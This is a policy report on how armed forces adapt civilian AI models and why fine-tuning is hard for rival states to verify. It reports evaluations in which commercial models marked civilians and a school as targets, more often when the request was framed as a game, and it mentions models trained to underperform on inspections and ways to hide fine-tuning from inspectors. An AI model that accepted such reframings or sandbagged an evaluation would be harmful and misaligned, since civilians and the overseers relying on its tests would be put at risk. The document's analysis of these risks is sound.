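A developer can also connect the model to tools. The model writes a command for another program, such as a map database, and the surrounding software runs it and returns the result. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests of general models that worked partly this way. In one test, a model received a written brief and wrote flight software for a simulated drone. After each flight, it saw how close the drone had come to the target and could revise the code. When the target was a parked vehicle in a conspicuous colour, Claude Opus 5 hit it on 80 per cent of launches, Kimi K3 on 15 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 on 5 per cent. In the hardest settings, all of them nearly always failed.

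The simulation was much simpler than a real flight. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, because it sells closed models and argues in the same article for limiting China's access to advanced chips. However, the most worrying scores came from its own products. If someone built a real drone this way, an investigator who recovered it might find only ordinary code, because the builder would have used the general model earlier, on another computer.

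Prompts, document collections and tool connections can reveal a system's purpose, as fine-tuning data can, because somebody chose them for a particular job. An inspector who found instructions about selecting targets and a link to a drone's camera would learn a great deal about that purpose. But the owner can delete those instructions in a second, and the model's weights will contain no trace of them.

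### When fine-tuning still pays

Drones are the clearest case. Hickey pointed out that a drone may not have time to wait for an answer from a distant data centre and can't carry much computing power. Chinese researchers disagree about how far this rules out large models. The Jamestown Foundation cites one paper that describes DeepSeek as small enough for drones, and experts at a PLA artillery academy who say that its R1 model is too big for small autonomous vehicles. The experts are surely right about the full version, whose 671 billion weights would take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. A model that fits on a small drone has less general ability, so training it for a single task is more worthwhile.

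Unusual sensors are another good reason to fine-tune. DINOv2, the general image model mentioned earlier, was unusable on radar images until researchers trained it on such images, and prompting would not have fixed the problem. Hickey also expects states to want to fine-tune models on sensitive material such as reconnaissance satellite images, which civilian developers are unlikely to have.

A closed network is a weaker reason to fine-tune. It rules out models that run only on their developers' servers, but an army can install an open-weight model on its own machines or pay a company to install a closed model there. Fine-tuning becomes more attractive if those machines can only run a small model, as with EdgeRunner's laptops.

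Armed forces may also fine-tune a model to stop it refusing legitimate work. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic military questions that they thought current models were likely to refuse. Armed forces have less need for this fine-tuning if a model's refusals are weak, and a study of commercial models in November 2026 found that many hardly refuse.

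### Commercial models and military targets

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three exercises run by the company, which evaluates AI models. In one, researchers built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists and ambulances, and asked models to mark targets in drone images of it. In another, longer exercise, models reported whether people were visible below a drone. Simulated strikes followed, and most models continued after seeing the aftermath. The third used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. An American strike on the school in February 2026 killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

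Researchers tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). They first asked plainly for military targets, then repeated the trials after presenting the task as a game. The table combines satellite figures from that article with drone figures from Wilkins's *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (2026).

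| What the model did | Model | Plain request | Presented as a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked at least one target in drone images | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| Marked at least one target in drone images | GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Marked the school in satellite images | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| Marked the school in satellite images | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| Marked the school in satellite images | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
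| Marked the school in satellite images | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one drone target 71 per cent of the time without the game. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, says that about half of the models identified targets immediately. Every model did so at least some of the time, though, and the rates varied widely. Each satellite percentage comes from 32 trials, so the two satellite figures for Opus 5.5 differ by a single trial, and the differences between the OpenAI models could easily be chance.

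These percentages measure willingness rather than skill. A model that marked every object in every drone image would score 100 per cent. Vals AI did not test targeting accuracy, compliance with the law of armed conflict or performance in real military systems, and did not ask the models to decide on strikes. Most of the drone images were computer-generated, which might have suggested a game even when the request didn't. That can't explain the satellite results, since those pictures were real. An army that wanted to avoid a mistake as grave as marking a school as a target would have good reason to restrict the model or train it further.

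None of the requests triggered a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and can block them. Anthropic had announced new classifiers against weapons development two months earlier, but these evidently didn't cover such requests or failed to detect them. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said the examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on changes to how its models handle drones and drone software.

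Vals considered general models impractical for live targeting for now, because they respond too slowly and need more computing hardware than a drone can carry. But it warned that people could use them to label large amounts of battlefield footage for training smaller systems. The labelled footage would be a fine-tuning dataset, and would again be strong evidence of a military purpose.

### ChatGPT, Grok and Claude in American service

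In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. It planned to offer the site to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both are allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT Mil is meant for planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms.

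The Pentagon has said little about how far these models differ from the civilian ones. In its announcement, it promised "a familiar commercial experience" that was also "tailored to warfighter needs". The main features it listed were chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (chatbots that users set up with their own instructions and reference documents). These features mostly help people give a model context without training it. OpenAI may also have changed the weights, for example to reduce refusals, but this isn't clear from the announcement. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, calls the Pentagon's new systems "military-tuned frontier AI models", which could mean fine-tuning or only different settings.

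Adopting a civilian model takes work even with little or no fine-tuning. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT after months of security testing, which Hickey lists as a conversion cost.

Claude was used more directly in military operations. It sorted and analysed information inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for military data. The United States used the platform to help strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike. Amodei said the military's use of Claude did not violate company policy because a human makes the final decision.

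Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, also denied that AI picks the targets. According to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, he said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that would cut the labour from 4,000 hours to four. Palantir sells the system, so these figures need independent support, and they don't show whether the plans are better.

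By then the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use the model for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Sankar said the change had no operational impact and that users now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. But *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) summarises a BBC report that the Pentagon missed its August deadline because so many systems contained Claude.

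It is unclear from these accounts whether Maven ran the ordinary Claude or a version adapted for government customers. But if users can replace one company's model with another's within months, the specifically military part of the system is probably Palantir's software and its connections to military data, rather than the weights of any one model.

### Chinese requests for commercial models

Chinese procurement notices offer similar evidence. McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describe PLA requests that go well beyond the translation and document work mentioned earlier. One was for a command system that would use DeepSeek to control a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could integrate DeepSeek and other large models and carry out "intelligent attack". Another request was for a DeepSeek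 model to use for propaganda and "psychological attack".

Some notices don't show whether the buyer plans any fine-tuning. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100 chips for research with a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model and a smaller one from Alibaba. By the earlier estimate, sixteen chips are more than enough to fine-tune all of the larger model's weights, but the laboratory could also use them just to run the models.

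CSET acknowledges that this evidence is limited. Probasco and colleagues had access only to public notices, and did not count them by technique or military task because many were too vague or covered several. The notices' small budgets suggested that the work was experimental. The PLA published the notices partly to attract companies that had not worked with it before, so the notices probably overrepresent commercial technology. Readers can't easily check the quotations because the notices are no longer online and the researchers omitted references to them. McFaul and Bresnick add that public notices do not support comprehensive claims about how widely the PLA has adopted AI.

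The number of DeepSeek requests is also small for such a large buyer. The Jamestown Foundation counted dozens on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. Still, a single notice about psychological attack is better evidence of purpose than a copy of DeepSeek, because anyone can download one.

### Hickey's assumptions two years later

Hickey judged in 2024 that civilian AI progress translated only weakly into military capability. Armed forces have since adopted civilian AI much more widely than that judgment suggests, though this doesn't necessarily mean they fight better.

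Anthropic's tests give some evidence that general progress carries over to tasks with military uses, though unevenly. Claude Mythos Preview located 6,000 photographs with a median error of 37 kilometres and Opus 5 with a median error of 181 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for top players of an online guessing game on a similar task. But Opus 5 beat Mythos Preview at steering the simulated drone. A model's general reputation is therefore only a rough guide to its military value.

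Hickey also wrote that every company producing frontier models was American, and that this provided some guardrails on military use. Chinese developers now make models close enough to the frontier to weaken that argument. Kimi K3, whose weights are public, located photographs about as accurately as Sonnet 5, with median errors of 385 and 384 kilometres. American ownership has not been much of a guardrail either, since the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's competitors when Anthropic insisted on limits.

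Hickey's view of hardware has held up better. Vals's remarks about speed and onboard computing confirm that drones still need different models from those used in office assistants. A weapon is also still easier to recognise than the software that helps to aim it.

### Looking beyond the model

If an army can use the same model as a bank, an outsider has to judge what the model is used for from evidence outside the model. Contracts are a good place to start, because buyers usually have to describe what they want. Outsiders could learn from the dispute with Anthropic which limits the Pentagon refused to accept, even without seeing the full contract.

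Rivals already judge models by where armed forces use them. In November 2026, Iran accused the United States of using Maven and Claude in military operations, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026). Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official had said in June that Grok was used in strikes on Iran. The official's statement was much better evidence of Grok's military use than examining its weights could have provided.

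Connected hardware can show military use just as clearly, as in the earlier example of a launcher detector inside a drone. But if a general model only receives a drone's video over a link, the model's owner can remove the link before an inspection.

Usage logs, the records of what people asked a model and how it answered, can be the most detailed evidence. Anthropic found people using its services for surveillance and weapons development because it monitors them for misuse. But a developer may see much less when a customer uses its model inside a military system. Amodei did not know what Claude had done in the Minab strike. If the PLA runs DeepSeek on its own servers, it holds the only logs, and a rival could read them only through an agreement, a leak or espionage.

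## Inspecting and verifying fine-tuning between states

A rival can usually see a country's usage logs and fine-tuning data only if their owner agrees to show them. A government with nothing to hide might want to agree, since a neighbour that wrongly suspects it of building military models may arm in response. Researchers have worked out methods it could use to try to prove that a particular model came from particular data. But the neighbour mainly wants to know that the government has no undisclosed models converted for military use, and nobody has a good method for proving that.

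### Monitoring large training runs

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them for months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a system in which the chips' built-in software would, at random moments, copy part of the model they were training and store a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. Even a slight change to the copy would give a completely different hash, so the owner could not swap in other weights later.

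The owner would also keep a record of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, read the stored hashes and ask for the training record behind each one. Chip-making countries would track sales so that inspectors knew which chips to sample from.

Huge runs are fairly easy to catch this way because they leave traces on so many chips. Shavit calculates that if an owner had 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to check only 60 of them a year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 400 times smaller, they would have to check 24,300. Watching the whole world for runs of 10²⁵ operations might take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 employed in 2021 by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian.

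Fine-tuning the military chatbot in the earlier cost example took 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 800,000 times fewer than that last threshold. One chip could do it in about 22 hours. In Shavit's calculations a chip saves a copy of its weights once every ten days on average, so the chance of it saving one during the run is only about 9 per cent. Even if inspectors checked every chip in the country, they would have about a 91 per cent chance of finding no evidence of the run.

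Saving copies more often would help but would interrupt the chips more often. Lowering the threshold would cover a vast amount of harmless work. A stock of 100,000 chips could complete about 40 million runs of this size in a year, and foreign inspectors would be entitled to an explanation of each one. Shavit acknowledges that fine-tuning can cause substantial harm and that the system does not apply to small-scale training, which people can often do on ordinary graphics cards. Enforcing rules on such training through hardware would mean policing personal computers, which Shavit considers unethical.

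Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest accounting for the use of all chips at sites large enough to matter. One of their more promising ideas is to restrict how much data can move in and out of a group of perhaps 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. The restriction would not prevent fine-tuning that fits inside one group, such as that of the US Army's TRACLM, which needed only four chips. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training and expect that agreements may later have to cover post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning.

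### Proving how a declared model was trained

If monitoring can't find a small run, the owner could volunteer the evidence. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way for a developer to convince an inspector that a model came from a stated dataset. They call this proof of training data, and it has five steps:

1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of every example and combines the hashes into a single number, the seed. A public program uses the seed to set the model's starting weights and the order of the examples.
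2. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. Each saved set is a checkpoint, and the training between two checkpoints is a segment.
3. Afterwards, the developer hands over the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The inspector recalculates the seed and checks that it gives the declared order.
4. The inspector looks for signs that each checkpoint came from the data declared for it. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, and this effect fades. The inspector can test for it with about 1 per cent of the data.
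5. The inspector picks some segments, particularly suspicious ones, and trains them again to see whether the result matches.

The first step prevents the developer from inventing a more innocent dataset later. If the examples are *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, H is the hash function and *r* is a number the developer chooses, then

seed = H( H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*d*ₙ), *r* )

Replacing one picture of a tank with a picture of a tractor would change the seed and therefore the order of all the examples, so the checkpoints would no longer match the new order.

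The last step can't require an exact match, because small differences in how chips calculate mean that no two runs end with identical weights. The inspector instead compares the mismatch with the amount of training in the segment:

relative error = distance between the repeated and declared checkpoints ÷ average distance the two runs moved the weights

Apart from the repeated training, the checks add about 1.3 per cent to the computing cost of the original run.

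Choi and colleagues tried to cheat their own system with GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million weights. In one attack they secretly added data to a single segment, either 50 per cent more text of the same kind or 5 per cent of computer code. The memorisation test missed this because an inspector can't test for unknown examples. But the weights had changed suspiciously much in that segment, and repeating the training exposed the difference. They warn that the system would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. A developer could also hide the unusual change in the weights by replacing some declared examples with secret ones.

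A military dataset can be small enough for this weakness to matter. If the chatbot's 50 million tokens were spread evenly through a pre-training run of one trillion tokens, they would make up 0.005 per cent of the data. An inspector would probably be unable to tell their effect from that of ordinary differences between chips.

Checking a declared fine-tuning run should be easier than checking pre-training. Inspectors could repeat every segment, which would cost about $64 for the chatbot. They would also not need to worry about specially chosen starting weights if the developer started from an open-weight model, which they could download themselves. However, the main experiments were on pre-training, and Choi and colleagues expect that the memorisation tests may need changes for models that go through a small dataset many times, as fine-tuning often does. The method also does not cover reinforcement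 learning, which OpenAI used when it tried to make gpt-oss dangerous. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its training data during the run, so the developer cannot commit to the data in advance.

Even a perfect proof would cover only the model that the owner presents. The owner could copy the base model, train the copy on launcher images in another building, and show inspectors an accurate record of the first model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists, as a topic for future research, how to prove that a given model was not trained on a given dataset. A rival state would want that proof for every copy of every model the country has.

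### Trusted chips

A more ambitious approach is to build verification into the chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that would see all the data and instructions going in and out. This processor could sign statements such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computing to train" without revealing anything else. Opening the case would erase the processor's secret signing key.

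Such chips could also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved chips elsewhere could decrypt them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a state could use this to show that its civilian models run only in known civilian data centres. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to proving that nobody has converted a civilian model to military use, because a military can't fine-tune a model without a readable copy of its weights.

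It could work only for models whose weights have never left the sealed chips, which rules out existing open-weight models, since an army could download one and train it on other hardware. In the companion report *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) would probably exempt consumer graphics cards from the scheme, although they expect malicious actors to use some for fine-tuning. They consider this tolerable because such actors would be unlikely to get hold of powerful models. That assumption looks weak because strong open-weight models are already in circulation.

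They also point out that breaking rules on AI development would require tampering with many chips, while breaking rules on fine-tuning could take only a few. Under one of their proposed safeguards, inspectors would take apart one in every thousand new devices, which would give them a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 sabotaged ones. An army that needed only four devices, as TRACLM's developers did, would face a 0.4 per cent chance of discovery at this stage. Other safeguards would raise that chance, but most of them also work best against large numbers of devices.

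The chips could not detect purpose directly. Searching a program for security flaws looks the same on a processor whether the user means to repair or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie add that a chip would have trouble detecting whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs. They suggest fitting trusted chips to military drones so that a state could prove, for example, that a human must approve each strike. But the state could stop providing proof at any time, and if war broke out it might replace the chips with unrestricted ones.

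None of this hardware exists in a form that rival states would trust. Petrie and colleagues think it could take several years to develop.

### Combining several checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification, since any one method can fail. The paper draws on published research and interviews with 18 experts, and many of the technologies it describes have yet to be built or tested. The scheme covers only "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Renting even 1,000 H100s for two months would cost about $4.2 million, so an attacker who spent $1 million on fine-tuning would be well below the limit.

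They discuss whether the layers could reveal small-scale use of a leading model. The table extends their reasoning to a fine-tuning run on one chip.

| Layer | How it works | Chance of detecting a one-chip run |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a trusted record of its work | Fair, if the run uses one of these chips |
| Network taps | Separate devices read data passing between chips | Uncertain, since one chip may exchange little with others |
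| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips do | Poor; one chip in 10,000 accounts for about 0.01 per cent of the power |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Poor, because few people need to know |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Poor, for the same reason |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Depends on knowing where to look |

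The last three layers might be better at detecting the rest of a conversion. One engineer can start a training run, but an army may need dozens of people to label images or write questions about its equipment. Any of them could disclose the work, and their contracts and payments leave records. Looking for these people and records would not help if another model wrote the data.

Baker and colleagues say their scheme might verify restrictions on specialised military models, such as limits on using weapons data in training. They add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. The scheme should be able to check 90 per cent of a leading model's training data, they say, but may not be able to check all of it. Checking 90 per cent would be impressive for most purposes, but it could miss all the data that matters for fine-tuning, since the missile-site detector learned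 from pictures of just 101 sites.

### What the evidence would give away

If a state agreed to open its fine-tuning data, a folder of labelled missile launchers would show a rival how sharp the state's satellite pictures are and which of the rival's launchers it had found. The satellites might have missed any launcher that wasn't in the folder, and the rival would know to keep hiding it the same way. Questions and answers written by staff officers could reveal how the state's army plans to fight.

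The state with the best case for openness may therefore have the most to lose from it. If it had trained a model only to track incoming missiles, sharing the training data could help support its claim that the model was defensive, but an attacker might also learn which flight paths were missing from the training. In a related example from Hickey, a government withholds test results because they show that its model can detect movements of mobile nuclear launchers.

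Choi and colleagues recognise that requiring the developer to disclose its data, weights and code is a difficulty for their method. They suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The developer would give the inspector only hashes and bring the files to the cluster for the tests.

That could protect the files while the inspector checked that a dataset had produced a model. But a hash doesn't reveal whether a picture shows a tank. Someone would also have to examine the content, or the two sides would have to agree on a program that examined it and reported only "military" or "civilian". Even short answers leak information if the inspector can ask enough questions. A rival allowed to ask whether the data included each of its 20 types of launcher would learn which ones the other side could recognise.

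Daley, writing about limits on large training runs, describes the general task as separating evidence that a state is complying from the secrets around it. Under Daley's proposed standard, "filterability", the inspected state must be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, rather than rely on their promise to ignore what they shouldn't see. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secret information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley does not think this shows that the approach would work against a hostile state.

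Filterability will probably be harder to achieve for fine-tuning than for the large training runs Daley discusses, because the signal inspectors need is in the content of the data, which is also what the state wants to keep secret. For a large training run, the signal can be a single number, the amount of computing used.

Daley also describes how suspicion can reinforce itself. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves its rival less certain. Politicians in the rival country then demand more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis can worsen this, because it helps inspectors infer secrets from harmless-looking records.

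Negotiators faced this problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also be spies. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests. An AI agreement could similarly cover large training runs but leave out fine-tuning.

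### From Monday's inspection to Friday's model

Even if inspectors could see everything, their findings would soon be out of date. An army team with its documents ready, working as fast as TRACLM's developers, could turn a civilian model into a military one in the three days after an inspection that found nothing wrong. If inspectors returned without warning about once a month, they would have roughly a 10 per cent chance of arriving during those three days.

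A team that had already trained a LoRA adapter would not need three days. The adapter in the earlier example is a 13-megabyte file, small enough to email. The team could run the plain civilian model on a server while the inspectors watched, then add the military adapter as soon as they left. Removing the adapter before the next visit would restore the original weights exactly.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. Shavit notes that the same kinds of centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or, if they run for longer in a different arrangement, for a bomb. Experts therefore estimate a country's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one weapon. The Obama administration said that its 2015 agreement with Iran had lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. Monthly inspections give other governments time to respond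 if the breakout time is a year, but not if it is three days.

The comparison with uranium enrichment is useful for planning inspections but misleading in several ways. Inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, and a country that diverts some of it has less left, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. Enrichment also needs a specialised plant, while a small fine-tuning job can run on any of millions of chips.

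The other important differences make fine-tuning less alarming than nuclear breakout. Breakout gives a country the material for a bomb, but three days of fine-tuning may only produce a chatbot that understands army jargon. If the country wants the model to guide a weapon, the breakout time should probably include integration and testing, which could take months or years and are easier to notice. The three-day figure matters most for software that is harmful by itself, such as a model for attacking computer networks.

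Daley warns that if a system detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. The proposed remedy is to check continuously during training. For large runs, this means watching a limited number of data centres, but for fine-tuning it would mean watching nearly every capable chip, including those in people's homes.

### Hickey's proposals and the missile treaty

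Hickey considers fine-tuning data revealing but doesn't propose inspecting it as a treaty measure. The main proposals are for states to test each other's models, agree on red lines and limit the weapons that models can control. Hickey draws on the INF Treaty, which banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and lasted until 2019. Inspectors counted the missiles, read their serial numbers and watched both sides destroy them.

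#### Testing each other's models

Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. Hickey suggests a digital version in which each country would let rivals test what its models can do. It would start with agreements between allies.

States can test a rival's open-weight models without a treaty. American and British government agencies tested China's Kimi K3 on simulated cyberattacks after its developer published the weights. Testing a rival's secret models is much harder. Scher and Thiergart explain that inspectors would have to know they had the right model, which they might confirm by checking that its weights and code matched those in use. Secure hardware could run the test without showing the model to the inspectors or the questions to the model's owner, though existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded state.

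The owner might also train the model to do badly. Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that resist this a very difficult open problem.

A good score would not reveal a military purpose either, because general civilian models already do well on tests of military rules. Mutual testing would be more useful if inspectors also tried fine-tuning the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it. They would then learn roughly how dangerous the model could become within days, but not whether anyone would make it so. They would also have less need to see the owner's data, because they could bring their own.

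#### Red lines

States could instead agree never to build models with certain abilities. Hickey's example is self-replication, where a model copies itself onto other machines. The INF Treaty depended on both sides agreeing that the missiles were destabilising. In 2024, Hickey saw no such agreement between the United States and China about AI.

A ban on an ability works poorly when fine-tuning is cheap, because a model that lacks the ability during an inspection could be trained to have it a few days later. A ban on a use, such as letting a model launch weapons without human approval, avoids this problem because it applies to any model, however its owner trained it. Proving compliance would still be difficult, since a drone that requests human approval during a demonstration might not do so during a war. But a witnessed violation would be clear evidence, without anyone having to reconstruct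 the model's training.

#### Missing instruments

The neutron detector described earlier let INF inspectors tell a banned missile from a permitted one without much disruption to the base.

Fujimoto and Benz, of America's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, list what AI inspectors would need before they could do anything comparable. States have no shared definitions of forbidden abilities and have not agreed which parts of a system (weights, code, training data or logs) they would let each other inspect. They also lack tamper-resistant safeguards and a trusted way to monitor computing in military AI projects.

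Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting computing for military AI alone, which would spare civilian developers. They suspect that risk rises more predictably with computing power in military systems than in general ones, but they have not tested this. The proposal is also partly circular, because inspectors would first have to know which computing was military. An army could train a model in a civilian data centre, or let a company do the expensive part of the training and use only a few chips of its own.

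They compare the situation with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a formal verification system. As with fine-tuning, private companies do much of the relevant biological research, many people can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. The political climate is also poor. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

#### Limits on weapons

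Hickey considers limits on weapons platforms more practical than limits on models. States could restrict which missiles, drones or other systems they combine with AI, or revise older treaties to account for improvements from AI. Hickey also hopes that AI will help verify compliance with such agreements by analysing satellite images and other sensor data.

A limit of 1,000 drones would be much easier to verify than a limit of 1,000 drones with a particular kind of AI. Inspectors can count drones, but Hickey concedes that they would struggle to confirm which model a weapon is running, because its owner can change the software so easily. The INF Treaty avoided this problem by banning missiles by range and requiring their destruction, so inspectors did not need to examine the guidance software.

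Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that states could promise not to build up huge fleets of drones, a promise that other states could check fairly well without special chips. They see two problems. A country might quickly arm a large civilian fleet, the same difficulty that led Vaynman and Volpe to place drones among the technologies hardest to control. AI might also make an army more effective without new weapons, for instance through better planning or cyberattacks, and counting drones would not reveal this.

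## Laws and licences that judge the base model

No treaty covers fine-tuning, but AI companies and governments already restrict models through licences, product laws and export controls. Many of these rules depend on properties of the base model, such as how much computing its training took or whether its weights are public. ChatBIT is a good test case for these rules because its developers openly described its military purpose, so if a rule fails to cover it, the reason is not a lack of evidence.

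| Rule | What decides whether it applies | A small military fine-tuning run | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama licences | Who uses the model, and for what | Banned, except for national security work by the United States and some allies | In force |
| EU duties for people who modify general models | Computing used for the change | Far below the threshold | Enforceable since August 2026 |
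| US control on exporting model weights | Computing used to train a closed model | Not covered | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| US guidance on training AI models | What a supplier knows about the end use | May need an export licence | Issued in May 2025 |
| China's controls on AI exports | Which technology leaves the country | Probably not covered if the base model is already public | Draft |

### Meta's licence and its exception

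The first LLaMA, which ChatBIT's developers most likely used, was licensed only for non-commercial research. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* banned use for "military purposes", and extended the ban to anything made from the model and any data it produced. ChatBIT clearly broke these terms, as would a separate military model trained on LLaMA's answers. If ChatBIT came from Llama 2 instead, the conclusion is much the same, because Meta's later use policy also forbade projects related to the military, warfare and espionage, as NDTV reported.

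Meta's licence ended automatically when a user broke it, but the downloaded file kept working. Meta could have sued in San Mateo County, California, where the licence requires all disputes to be heard, but a judge there has no practical way to make a PLA institute delete a model. Meta told Reuters that military use violated its terms. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* pointed out that the company has little control over models running on servers in other countries.

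Such terms have more effect on companies that do business in the United States and could lose a lawsuit there. An American defence contractor would want Meta's permission. Meta gave this permission on 4 November 2024, when Clegg (2024) announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Llama was available to American defence and national security agencies and the companies supporting them, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

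In late 2024 Meta extended the exception to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions. The exception did not cover ChatBIT's developers, who did not work for the United States or any of these partners. Using the same weights, fine-tuned on the same 100,000 dialogues, could therefore be lawful for a user in Virginia but a breach of contract for one in Beijing. Meta's rule depends more on the user and the use than on the base model, so enforcing it requires somebody to find out about both. Meta kept the military ban in its terms for Llama 4, which also forbid users to remove the model's safety measures.

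The EU AI Act gives developers of open-source models fewer duties, but only if their licence lets anyone use and modify the model. A research-only licence like the first LLaMA's doesn't qualify. The European Commission accepts bans on dangerous uses if they are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular users. It is unclear whether a military ban that exempts only the armed forces of the United States and chosen allies would meet those conditions.

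### Europe's one-third threshold

The EU AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. A provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale threats to public safety.

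Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too, but the Act doesn't specify when. The Commission addressed this in guidelines in July 2025, and PPC Land (2025) published the text. A modifier becomes a provider only by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission compares two amounts of computing:

operations used for the modification > ⅓ × operations used to train the original model

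Pre-training the 13-billion-weight model in the earlier example took about 7.8 × 10²² operations, so the threshold is 2.6 × 10²². Fine-tuning it on the military dialogues took 1.2 × 10¹⁹, about 2,200 times less than the threshold. To reach the threshold with the same dataset, the developer would have to train on it more than 6,600 times instead of three, and pay about $143,000 instead of $64.

If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a fixed one instead, which is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. The military run would be about 2,800 times too small for the first and 285,000 times too small for the second.

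Even an expensive attack could stay below the threshold. The computing to train gpt-oss-120b would have cost about $6.2 million, so someone could spend $1 million on fine-tuning it and use only half of the computing the threshold allows.

The 13-billion-weight base model might also fall outside the rules. The European Commission generally treats a model that produces text as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, and this one took slightly fewer. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a model below that threshold can still qualify if it handles a wide range of tasks well.

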